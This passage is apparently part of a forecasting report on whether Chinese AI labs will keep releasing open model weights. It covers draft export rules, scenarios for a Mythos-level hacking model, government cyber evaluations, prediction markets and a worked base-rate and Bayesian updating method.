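Commentators disagreed about how much this changed. CNAS called the draft a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed that export control usually does not mean an export ban. Xu also pointed out that one part applied immediately, requiring companies to register certain transfers from 16 October, including exports already under way.

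The first known results favour Xu's reading. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. If the account was right, registration took six days at most. The approval gave the two developers official permission for something they had previously done without asking for it, rather than opening a new market. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

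Chinese developers have continued to publish weights since registration began:

| Model | Launch | Weights | Registration reported by 22 October? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, updated version | 17 October | By 20 October | Yes |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 19 October | 23 October | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | No |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December | 4 December | No |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | None by 5 December | No |

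MiniMax published M3.1 Flash's weights the day after the announcement, so it may have waited for clearance. But a four-day lag is ordinary for MiniMax, which took over three weeks to publish M2.7's weights. The "no" entries mean little because the announcement came before those three models launched.

The draft does not convincingly explain why Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's weights. Alibaba released a smaller model of the same generation in December, so it evidently had a way to publish weights under the new procedure. Officials could have treated the larger model differently, but Alibaba had withheld flagship models before the procedure existed.

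Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the final catalogue is to follow. Forecasts would depend most on whether its hacking entries cover general-purpose models and how long a licence takes. If a developer launched a flagship model and then waited 100 days for permission to release the weights, the model would count as withheld even though the ministry had approved the release.

Accounts of the October draft do not mention two other ideas from July: the proposed national security offence and limits on who may fund start-ups.

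If the government blocked a release, outsiders might not be able to tell. The developer would probably announce further testing or stop mentioning the weights. There would be stronger reason to suspect a block if a company dropped a promise to release weights by a certain date without any commercial reason, or if several companies with different businesses did so within a few weeks. The April 2026 alarm did not meet that standard, because the companies soon made different decisions about releasing weights.

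### Which risks would move officials

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Webster's August article gives the most developed explanation. He expects officials to restrict releases only when the risks they cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

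Officials count some of those benefits as security. Cheung and Wang point out that banks, ministries and the armed forces can run downloaded models offline on classified data, and that no supplier can cut them off. Chinese chip makers can also tune their products to published models. Developers could provide both benefits without publication by giving these users the weights privately. But publication also brings free improvements from developers worldwide, which matter more to a country short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power.

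Webster discounts the risk from dissidents because the state monitors the main platforms. Schneider raised a different political danger, that a hacker with a strong open model could steal embarrassing state secrets and publish them from abroad. Webster's argument does not address this danger because leaking documents to a foreign newspaper, unlike organising a revolt, does not require access to Chinese platforms.

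Webster thinks cyberattacks could lead Beijing to stop labs from releasing model weights. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, and Beijing still let Moonshot publish it. Beijing might decide differently about a much stronger model, especially if an attack using a Chinese model damaged China's reputation. Ottinger's example was an attack that shut down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in another country.

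But Webster does not think a high score on hacking tests would be enough. Webster argues that Chinese systems were already exposed to skilled foreign governments, so an open model would create a new danger only if it helped attackers who had the expertise, computing power and motive, and lacked only a better model. An engineer at Z.ai similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people can run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which can, already has stronger ones. This argument holds better for foreign states than for criminals, who could rent the hardware for a few million dollars.

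A biological or chemical weapon could also change officials' minds, and Webster thinks a convincing laboratory demonstration might be enough. Even then, officials could require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. Webster does not claim that these measures would work, but releases could continue as long as officials believed they did.

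Webster argued that American models would give Beijing early warning of new dangers, assuming the common estimate that they lead Chinese models by six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind by Raschka's measure when its weights came out, so officials may have less warning than Webster assumed.

The October draft came two months after Webster's article and partly supports it. Officials singled out malicious software, one of the risks he thought could prompt them to act, and chose licences and narrow prohibitions over a general ban. They acted without any publicly known disaster involving a Chinese model, so a forecaster who waits for an incident before raising their estimate of the chance of government action could be too late.

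## Current forecasts, and the case of a Mythos-level model

The most detailed forecasts still open in December 2026 depend on a model that no Chinese developer is known to have built, one as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and judged it too dangerous to release widely. Sempere (2026), writing for the forecasting group Sentinel, reported that the company gave it only to large technology and security firms, through Project Glasswing, and that the model had already found thousands of flaws in browsers and operating systems. If a Chinese lab built an equivalent, the lab and the government would have to decide whether to let the public download it.

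"Mythos-level" is a loose standard. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version, Mythos Preview, on a range of hacking tests. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview in June with Mythos 5, which did modestly better. Anyone predicting a Chinese Mythos-level model therefore needs to specify the version and tests they mean, and few forecasters have.

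### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

ChinaTalk published *China's Mythos Moment* on 18 July 2026, the day after Xi's speech in Shanghai. It describes three hypothetical scenarios for what happens after Z.ai builds a Mythos-level model called GLM 6.

In the open-release scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of launch. Security specialists soon discover that GLM 6 can find previously unknown flaws, while businesses adopt it because it is cheap and excellent. Officials worry about attacks on Chinese companies, which had no early access to Mythos to help them fix their systems, but they don't restrict the model because they also see a chance to dominate the world market. They then start testing later models for hacking skill before release, so licensing tightens in this scenario too.

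In the staged-access story, ministries and large state companies such as State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, use GLM 6 first and repair their own systems. Officials keep extending the evaluation because none of them wants to be blamed for a bad release. Trusted technology companies get access after two months, and other Chinese firms some months later. Z.ai eventually sells the full model through an API and publishes the weights of a weakened version.

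In the secret-use story, the internet regulator summons Z.ai's leaders two days after they submit the model for review. The government runs the full version on its own premises for uses that include defence, and the public gets a weakened one. The regulator also stops other labs from publishing their weights, making this the only one of the three stories in which the whole industry closes its models.

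The 90-day rule works poorly in the last two scenarios. The count starts when any paying customer can use a model, so it would never start for a model confined to ministries. If Z.ai released the weights of a weakened version on launch day, its flagship could be recorded as open while the state kept the better model to itself. Forecasters interested in this case need a separate question about the strongest model a lab is known to have.

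Four members of ChinaTalk's staff estimated how likely each story was:

| Forecaster | Open release | Staged access | Secret state use | Weights withheld at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% | 80% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% | 55% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% | 65% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% | 67.5% |

On average they gave a two-in-three chance that the weights would be withheld at first. That is far above the 10 per cent of 2026 flagships withheld by the seven developers usually associated with open models, but that rate comes from ordinary launches. The four were estimating what would happen once a model crossed a line that no model in the release record is known to have crossed.

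Excluding Irene Zhang's forecasts, which look like the outlier, lowers the average for secret use from 22.5 to 15 per cent but raises the average for open release only from 32.5 to 33.3 per cent. She disagrees with her colleagues much more about what the government would do with the model than about whether the public could download it. On public access, the main disagreement is between Schneider and Zakaria.

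### Why the four estimates differ

Schneider argues that the state's benefits from open models, such as good publicity and damage to American AI companies, are spread thinly, while the harm falls on a security service that does not want to share hacking tools. He adds that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have no second product that free models would help them sell, the way free models help Nvidia sell chips. He still thinks nationalisation is unlikely, because he believes Xi learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce breakthroughs by itself. He expects tighter rules and small state shareholdings instead.

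Zakaria gives more weight to what Beijing had done. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 after Mythos with no sign of close scrutiny, and Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3 in the same way. Moonshot published K3's weights nine days after his estimate, so that evidence held up. But neither model was at Mythos level, so officials who ignored those launches might still stop a more dangerous one, and Zakaria expected developers to seek informal approval before releasing such a model.

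Ottinger thinks parts of the leadership want Chinese developers to have the best possible tools, and that everyone with the expertise to brief officials on the risks also has a stake in the AI race, so they might play down the dangers. She considers secret use the least likely outcome because private companies have done so well without the state that officials may doubt they could do better.

Irene Zhang gives most weight to how Chinese officials talk about prevention and how the state has treated strategic technology before. In June a vice minister of the state planning agency called for stronger prevention of AI risks, which she takes as an instruction to regulators to act early. China kept its nuclear and satellite programmes secret for years and built hidden industrial cities in the 1960s and 1970s. She argues that a model would be easier to hide than a factory, since outsiders cannot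 even confidently estimate how much computing power China has. Her main doubt is about the researchers, because China has few leading ones, they know each other, and many have overseas experience. She thinks Beijing is probably wary of bringing some of them into secret work but may have no alternative, which is why she imagined the regulator absorbing part of Z.ai instead of building a secret lab from scratch.

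Events since July support both sides. October's draft export rules singled out technology for generating malicious code, as Schneider and Irene Zhang might have expected. But officials reportedly cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax to publish within days, and Moonshot later released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both events fit Zakaria's view that Beijing interferes little in practice.

The draft also makes it more plausible that a company could sell a Mythos-level model to anyone through an API without publishing the weights, because it does not restrict API access. ChinaTalk did not write a separate story for this outcome, although Zakaria mentioned that GLM 6 might launch closed, as Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes do. Some of the 32.5 per cent for open release therefore belongs to launches without weights. If developers kept one in ten flagships closed for commercial reasons even when officials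 did not interfere, the chance of open weights would be about 29 per cent.

These estimates deserve less confidence than four independent ones would, because the forecasters are colleagues who had debated the subject together. The estimates also have no deadline, though Schneider wrote of the next two years. Irene Zhang's highest estimate was for secret use, and it may be impossible to score because, as she noted, nobody outside would find out if it happened. Schneider relied partly on the claim that Chinese labs had already begun closing their models to make money, but most of the flagships launched since April contradict that claim.

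### When a Chinese lab might get there

ChinaTalk's percentages apply only after a Chinese lab has a Mythos-level model. Sentinel has published two easily confused forecasts relevant to when that might happen. The first appeared on 13 April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The second is from that summer, and the source for it is a reader's question asking Sentinel how the two forecasts fit together.

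| | April forecast | Summer forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Who must build the model | Anyone | A Chinese developer |
| Must the weights be public? | Yes | No |
| Required ability | "Mythos-level", undefined | At least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Answer | 15 December 2026 on average, with a 90% range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028 | 73% by March 2027, with a range from 65% to 80% |

The reader asked whether Sentinel had lowered its standard or moved its estimate back. Sentinel replied that the forecasts looked consistent because it considered Mythos and Claude Fable, the version Anthropic sells more widely, similarly capable. The reader then noticed that one forecast gave an average date, while the other gave a 73 per cent chance by a later date.

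A rough conversion puts the April and summer forecasts on the same scale. If the April forecast meant a 50 per cent chance by 15 December 2026 and a 95 per cent chance by 29 May 2028, with the probability rising steadily in between, it would imply 59 per cent by the end of March 2027. The figure would be somewhat higher if forecasters thought the months just after December more likely than those in 2028. The summer forecast should be higher anyway, because a closed Chinese model would be enough to meet its condition.

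The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025. At that pace, the best models would have reached 160 in March 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic's own graph shows Mythos Preview at about 161, but the scores are only roughly comparable because Anthropic used some internal tests.

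Sentinel's deadline therefore gave Chinese labs about a year to match the frontier of March 2026. Epoch's earlier comparison of the two countries found an average lag of seven months and a maximum of fourteen. A Chinese model would therefore reach 160 in October 2026 with the average lag, or in May 2027 with the longest. On those dates, 73 per cent looks reasonable and perhaps a little cautious. Sentinel explained that it was cautious because Chinese labs would get there if existing trends continued, but might not obtain enough chips to sustain those trends.

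A score of 160 would not show that a model can hack as well as Mythos, because the index measures general ability. For example, Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for building web pages within a day of K3's launch (The Wire China, 2026), but government testers found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking.

For the same reason, multiplying Sentinel's 73 per cent by ChinaTalk's 67.5 per cent does not give a sound forecast of withholding. The product, 49 per cent, would rely on a general-ability threshold instead of the hacking threshold that would alarm officials. It would also include secret models, which could never satisfy Sentinel's question because outsiders cannot test a model they cannot use.

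Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie made the boldest prediction about timing. In June 2026 Elon Musk said that Chinese models would reach the level of Fable 5 by the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it would not take that long, according to PulseAugur's *Elon Musk's Fable 5 timeline for Chinese AI challenged by Z.ai CEO*. ChinaTalk reports the reply as a prediction that China would match Mythos before the end of 2026. These are different standards, and a Chinese model could reach the level of Fable 5 without matching Mythos. Tang predicted only that the model would exist, not that its weights would be released. The Strategist mentioned similar estimates in July, the shortest of which was four months, or until about late November.

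### How close Chinese models have come

The best public measurement of the distance is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI, a British government body, and CAISI, an American one, tested K3 before Moonshot published its weights. They released their results on 23 July.

One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking, and 28.5 for the best American models. That put K3 about a third of the way from GLM-5.2 to the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven.

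The other main test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The gap between K3 and the leading models was wider at the most serious stage, where an attacker takes full control of the target. K3 reached that stage in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in an average of 20.

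These results put K3 clearly below Mythos level in July. UK AISI and CAISI still concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no defenders, so success there overstates what a model could do against an alert company. The assessment was also preliminary, and the testers based their overall rating of K3 on ExploitBench alone.

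Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also compared the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models and found that the gap in hacking ability had shrunk during 2026, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

Several Chinese models released since then could be closer to the level of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is the most interesting because Z.ai said it had more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. If that improvement carried over to ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would score at least 48 per cent. This is speculative, and an average score would not show whether the model could reach the most serious stage. But Z.ai has already published the model's weights. If later tests placed GLM-5.3 at the level of Mythos Preview, the open-release scenario would already have occurred, unnoticed, in September.

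Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score on Artificial Analysis's progress index that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached only in September, so a Chinese lab has arguably caught up with the first Fable in general ability. But Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's hacking skills. A lab that does this can release downloadable weights for a model near the frontier without ever crossing the threshold that ChinaTalk's forecasters were considering, which would leave their question unresolved.

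Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.4, came out in late November. Willison describes an unusual design that runs some layers several times, which makes the model effectively deeper without adding parameters. Z.ai presented the model as an advance in coding. Coding skill is related to hacking skill, but coding results can't replace a direct test of hacking.

On 5 December, with 26 days left, Tang's prediction was close to true for general ability and unconfirmed for hacking. Sentinel's April forecast gave 15 December as the average date for an open Mythos-level model. It put about half the probability on later dates, so it won't have failed if no such model is out by then.

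### Arguments that openness will last

Matt Sheehan bases his case for continued openness on its political advantages for Beijing, which can be large. In June, for example, Anthropic cut off international access to Fable 5, and The Strategist notes that Z.ai released a large open model one day later. Foreign companies that had just lost an American supplier could download a Chinese replacement that no government could take back. If Beijing ordered Chinese labs to withhold their weights, it would give up that advantage, and customers would have reason to distrust its later promises.

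If Sheehan is right, Beijing would probably tolerate considerable risk before ordering labs to stop releasing weights, because the political damage would be immediate and the harm from release only possible. Schneider replies that the people who bear the risk have more influence than those who enjoy the benefits. Beijing could also keep much of its foreign goodwill by releasing the weights of models a few months behind its best, because most customers do not need a model that can break into networks. The political case for open release is therefore strong in general but weaker for a Mythos-level model.

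In July, an analysis in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), predicted "a bit of both" open release and withholding, because companies earn money in different ways and both approaches serve the state. American governments have likewise promoted their technology abroad while restricting the most sensitive parts. This general forecast is hard to test because Chinese developers already publish some flagship models and withhold others. The article ends with a more specific claim, that nobody should be surprised if China is less willing to share a frontier model "of unprecedented power". On the Mythos case, ASPI and the average ChinaTalk forecaster largely agree.

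In a list of bets that Interconnects (2026) published on 15 April, Nathan Lambert expected Chinese open-weight labs to run into funding difficulties before their competitors, "as soon as later this year", and the effects to show in their models' abilities three to nine months later. He thinks only real revenue attracts enough investment to keep improving models quickly. Labs with talented staff can keep up on established benchmarks until the money runs short, so their good results give little warning.

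By that reasoning, the shrinking gap of late 2026 is weaker evidence against Lambert than it first appears. If funding trouble began as late as December 2026, its effects would show between March and September 2027. The financial signs so far are mixed. Z.ai lost heavily in 2025, but Alibaba's AI revenue has grown fast and Moonshot had more demand for K3 than it could serve.

Lambert predicted slower progress, which doesn't necessarily mean closed weights. A lab short of cash might withhold its flagship model's weights to earn more from it, or keep releasing open models that fall further behind. In the second case, a Chinese Mythos-level model would arrive later, and Beijing could postpone its decision.

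In Interconnects, Lambert also bet that bans on open models would prove impossible to implement. He argued that if America banned powerful open models, another country would train and publish them, because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving it to millions of people. This argument is less reassuring if Beijing imposes the ban, since Chinese labs make the leading open models. By Raschka's figures, a Chinese ban in early December would have left users with an American model 84 days behind the best Chinese one. That lag would only inconvenience most of them, and Lambert expected American open models to start regaining users in early 2027 anyway.

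He has since reconsidered part of his position. On 30 October, Lambert and Brand's (2026) newsletter ran an article headlined "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?", after a month in which researchers disclosed an unusual number of critical software flaws. A prominent open-model supporter's change of mind would not affect Beijing directly, but the disclosures that prompted it could worry officials anywhere.

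### What prediction markets offer

Searches of Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi found no live question on whether Chinese developers will publish the weights of their flagship models. The only earlier markets directly on this subject were Mowshowitz's two about DeepSeek. Manifold has resolved the first, and the release of V4 should have settled the second.

The nearest questions concern capability, and the available prices are months old:

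| Site | Question | Price | Date of price | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Will a Chinese company have the best model by 31 December 2026? | 9% | 17 May 2026 | $10,577 |
| Kalshi | Will a Chinese model rank first before 2027? | 12% | 8 June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Manifold | Will an open model beat Claude Opus 4.5 before the end of 2026? | 75% | March 2026 | 879 mana |

Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* depends on a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers. The Kalshi question, whose terms appear in Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*, uses the same kind of ranking. A closed Chinese model could win either bet, so a price of 9 or 12 per cent doesn't measure whether Chinese labs will release their weights. The prices show that traders in the spring saw about a one-in-ten chance that a Chinese lab would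 have to decide during 2026 whether to release the weights of a world-leading model. They made those bets before Kimi K3, and only about $10,000 had been traded on Polymarket, so one person could have moved the price there.

Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* requires downloadable weights, but the model can come from any country. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Fable 5.1, a much later model than Opus 4.5, on Artificial Analysis's progress index. The market should therefore resolve yes on its plain terms, which would give its 75 per cent forecast a good Brier score of 0.06. It would have resolved the same way if every Chinese lab but one had withheld its weights.

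A forecasting question's title can reveal little about what the question measures. In January 2024, 37 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) gave an 81 per cent chance, and the question resolved "yes" five weeks later, almost a year before DeepSeek-R1. Its standard for "frontier", whatever it was, was far easier to meet than the one in most later arguments about Chinese models, and it did not depend on whether anyone could download them.

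## Making a forecast and updating it

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max went on sale on 16 November 2026 without downloadable weights, and its 90-day window ends on 14 February 2027. It is a good model to practise on because anyone can make a forecast now and check it within weeks. The arithmetic is short, but the result means little unless the question has a clear answer.

### Writing a question that can be settled

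Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test named after the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to say for certain how it came out. "Will Alibaba go closed?" fails because that person would have to ask which model, by when and what "closed" means. A better version is "Will Alibaba let the public download the weights of Qwen4-Max by the end of 14 February 2027, Beijing time?"

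That question still needs detailed resolution rules. A question about DeepSeek's next flagship model needs more of them, because nobody outside the company knows the model's name or launch date.

| Clause | Qwen4-Max | DeepSeek's next flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen4-Max, as launched on 16 November 2026 | The first model launched from 6 December 2026 to 30 June 2027 that DeepSeek presents as its most capable general-purpose model |
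| Deadline | 14 February 2027 | 90 days after any paying customer can first use it |
| Files that count | The full-size language model, even if text-only; smaller Qwen4 models do not count | The full-size model |
| Licences that count | Any licence, if the public can download without individual approval | The same |
| Evidence | Files on the developer's own Hugging Face or ModelScope page | The same |
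| No launch | Does not apply | The question is void |

A forecast's start date matters as much as its deadline. Mowshowitz's first DeepSeek market started counting a year too early, so it resolved on a release that hardly tested the prediction. Previews cause similar problems. According to noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026), the model's July preview was available through Alibaba's Token Plan and two of its coding platforms, so some paying customers may have had the model two weeks before the API launch.

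A developer's release dates can differ from those in the press. Qwen's release list on GitHub dates the release of the Qwen3.8-Max weights to 12 August, a day earlier than Yicai did. A one-day difference doesn't matter if the weights come out after ten days, but it could decide a bet with a 90-day deadline if they come out around day 90.

The evidence clause requires files rather than an announcement because either can appear without the other. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the bet resolved "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. A question that relied on DeepSeek's launch notice for V4-Pro could have resolved incorrectly in the same way, since the notice did not mention the weights that DeepSeek published that day.

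Voiding the question if DeepSeek launches nothing keeps uncertainty about the launch date out of the forecast. A separate question can cover delays.

### The voided RAND question

Defining the flagship, or the frontier, by a score on a public index is risky, as shown by what happened to a 2025 question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the American think tank's crowd-forecasting programme.

RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked how high DeepSeek's best model would score on Artificial Analysis's main index at the end of 2025. The question opened on 1 May 2025, when DeepSeek's best model was R1, with a score of 60. Forecasters chose between score ranges, and the published score on the last day of the year was to determine the correct one. An administrator voided the question without stating a reason. The initiative also voided a matching question about OpenAI before its closing date.

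The most likely reason is that the index changed. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists three new versions released while the question was open. On 5 August the company replaced two mathematics tests with a newer one and added a test of following instructions. The next day it added a test of reasoning over long documents, and on 2 September it added two tests of AI agents. By then the index combined ten tests instead of seven, so a score of 79 in December would not have been comparable to a 79 in May.

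In comments that RAND Forecasting Initiative published with the question, forecasters had raised the risk that the index would change. One pointed out that OpenAI's o1 had scored 90 under an earlier index and 62 under its replacement. Another doubted that the index would change again within seven months, but thought RAND should void the question if it did, since there was "not much point trying to forecast with moving goalposts".

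The scale shifted further in January 2026, when the top score fell from 73 to 50 with the release of version 4.0 of the index, The Decoder reported. In August 2026, Willison noted a score of 53 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, seven points below R1's May 2025 score, though V4-Pro is a far stronger model. Raschka therefore records the date and index version with every score.

A forecasting question can still be resolved when its source changes. Good Judgment Open (2025), another forecasting site, asked where Elon Musk's company xAI would rank on a public leaderboard. When the leaderboard's owners rearranged their website, the organisers added a note specifying which table would count, and the question resolved normally. Using a rank also helped, because a change of scale affects ranks less than scores. The RAND question could have named version 2.0 of the index, with a fallback if Artificial Analysis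 stopped publishing it.

A forecast about open weights is simplest without indexes. The developer's description of its model at launch is usually enough to identify the flagship, and a named judge can decide the unclear cases.

### A base rate for each developer

Joseph Matveyenko, who had the best accuracy score in a RAND tournament, starts from historical data, according to RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*. For a developer that has opened *s* of its *n* flagships within 90 days, a simple estimate of the chance that it will open the next one is:

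(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that the developer has the same unknown chance of opening each flagship, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first launch. The formula gives the average of that chance after *n* launches. In effect, it adds one imaginary open flagship and one imaginary closed one to the record.

DeepSeek has opened seven out of seven, so its estimate is 8 ÷ 9, or 89 per cent. Using the raw share would give an estimate of 100 per cent, which no later evidence could change. Alibaba has opened one of the four Max models with settled verdicts, so its estimate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33 per cent.

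| Record | Opened | Chance of opening the next | Chance of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 7 of 7 | 89% | 11% |
| Z.ai | 7 of 7 | 89% | 11% |
| MiniMax, if M3 opened in time | 6 of 6 | 88% | 13% |
| Moonshot | 6 of 7 | 78% | 22% |
| Alibaba, all flagships | 3 of 7 | 44% | 56% |
| Alibaba, Max models only | 1 of 4 | 33% | 67% |
| ByteDance, 2025 only | 0 of 3 | 20% | 80% |
| Seven developers usually associated with open models | 32 of 37 | 85% | 15% |

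The pooled figure in the last row is an unreliable guide to any single company. It is close to the rates for DeepSeek and Z.ai because those two made 14 of the 37 launches, but it is badly wrong for Alibaba. If Alibaba opens a third of its Max models, a forecaster who gives each an 85 per cent chance of opening will average a Brier score of about 0.49, against 0.22 for one who says 33 per cent. The pooled figure also changes whenever one company launches more often, even if no company changes its policy.

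The rule treats launches as separate trials, which can overstate the openness of developers that launch often. Grouping DeepSeek's seven launches into the R1, V3 and V4 families leaves three trials, all of them open, and lowers the estimate to 80 per cent. For Qwen4-Max, a forecaster can use the Max record, which is more relevant and gives a 67 per cent chance of withholding, or the full Alibaba record, which is longer and gives 56 per cent.

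### Updating after 30 days without weights

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 67 per cent chance of withholding is odds of 2 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the sign appears in the two cases:

likelihood ratio = P(sign, if the developer withholds) ÷ P(sign, if it opens within 90 days)

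A sign with a ratio of 1 gives no reason to change the forecast. Suppose the sign is that a developer has sold a flagship model for 30 days without releasing its weights. Every flagship whose weights the developer ends up withholding shows this sign, so the numerator is 100 per cent.

The denominator of the likelihood ratio comes from the models held back in April 2026. Two flagships from that group are known to have opened, GLM-5.1 after 11 days and MiniMax M2.7 after about 25, so neither was still closed on day 30. Two cases are too few to justify an estimate of zero. Laplace's rule instead gives (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 25 per cent, which makes the likelihood ratio 100 ÷ 25 = 4. Using all six flagships that opened late in 2026 would give a ratio of 8. Both ratios are illustrative because the samples are tiny.

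Qwen4-Max will reach day 30 on 16 December. If Alibaba has not published the weights by then, the Max record's odds of 2 to 1 become 8 to 1, an 89 per cent chance of withholding. The same month of silence would mean something different from another starting point:

| Starting record | Chance of withholding at launch | After 30 days, ratio of 4 | After 30 days, ratio of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11% | 33% | 50% |
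| Alibaba, all flagships | 56% | 83% | 91% |
| Alibaba, Max models only | 67% | 89% | 94% |

For DeepSeek, even the higher ratio may be too low, because a single week without weights would be unusual for that company. It has published every flagship's weights at or close to launch, whereas the April models had all already launched without theirs. Alibaba took at least nine days to release the weights of the only Max model it has opened, so the absence of weights on launch day would be weak evidence that it will withhold Qwen4-Max's.

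On 5 December the model had been on sale for 19 days. One of the two April flagships that later opened was still closed at the same stage, so the rule gives (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 50 per cent, and a ratio of 2. That brings the odds to 4 to 1, for an illustrative forecast of an 80 per cent chance of withholding. Using the full Alibaba record would give 71 per cent.

The forecasts for the two dates should be consistent. A forecast of 80 per cent today and 89 per cent on 16 December implies a 10 per cent chance that Alibaba publishes the weights in between, because 0.9 × 89 per cent is about 80 per cent. A forecaster who finds that 10 per cent far too high or low should change one of the two forecasts.

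New evidence can also lower the forecast. When Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max, it said the weights were "scheduled for release next week", and it released them on time. Suppose it made a similar promise for Qwen4-Max on 16 December, and that a company that will open its model is ten times as likely to make such a promise as one that will withhold it. The promise would also explain the delay, so the forecaster should drop the ratio for silence and go back to odds of 2 to 1 in favour of withholding. Multiplying by one tenth gives odds of 1 to 5, or a 17 per cent chance of withholding.

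Small, frequent revisions of this kind seem to improve accuracy. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) told participants that the most accurate forecasters updated more often than average.

### A separate branch for the government

The base rates come from a period in which no government order is publicly known to have stopped a release. An order could stop many at once, so it needs its own branch. If *g* is the chance that Beijing blocks flagship releases during the period, and *c* is the chance that the company withholds its model for its own reasons, then:

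P(withheld) = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *c*

The rough base rate for a new crackdown on technology companies is 12 per cent a year, or 3 per cent over 90 days. A ban on open weights should be rarer, but October's draft export rules make one more likely. The examples here use an illustrative 5 per cent chance of a ban within 90 days. Including it raises DeepSeek's chance of withholding weights from 11 to 16 per cent, but Alibaba's chance of withholding a Max model only from 67 to 68 per cent. Five per cent would be far too low for a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. ChinaTalk's staff thought, on average, that such a model had a two-in-three chance of being withheld at first.

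The branch matters most in forecasts about several companies. Take four developers that would each withhold their next flagship 10 per cent of the time for commercial reasons. With the government branch added, each has a 14.5 per cent chance of withholding. Someone who treats the four as independent will multiply that figure by itself and get a very different picture from someone who keeps the shared cause separate:

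| Next flagships withheld | Treated as independent | With a shared 5% government branch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| One, two or three | 46.5% | 32.7% |
| All four | 0.04% | 5.0% |

The average number of closures is 0.58 in both columns, but the chance that all four close is over 100 times higher with the shared branch. A business that keeps three other Chinese models in reserve in case DeepSeek closes is much less protected than the middle column suggests.

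A shared cause also makes one company's decision to withhold weights evidence about the others. If DeepSeek were one of these four and withheld its next flagship, the chance that the government was responsible would rise from 5 per cent to 0.05 ÷ 0.145, or 34 per cent. Moonshot's chance of withholding would then rise from 14.5 to 41 per cent. If Alibaba withholds Qwen4-Max, the same calculation raises the chance of a government block only from 5 to 7 per cent, because Alibaba often withholds Max models without being told to.

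Officials could block one company and not another, since they reportedly cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax by name in October. Such selective intervention would weaken the link between companies' decisions. Competition can even push companies in opposite directions.

### What each sign is worth

In the table, "strong" means a likelihood ratio of about 10 or more (or 0.1 or less, for signs of opening), "moderate" means roughly 3 to 10, and "weak" means less than 3. Each grade is an illustrative judgement based on a few cases.

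| Sign | Points towards | Worth | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several unrelated developers drop dated promises within weeks | Withholding by all | Strong | Their commercial reasons would seldom coincide |
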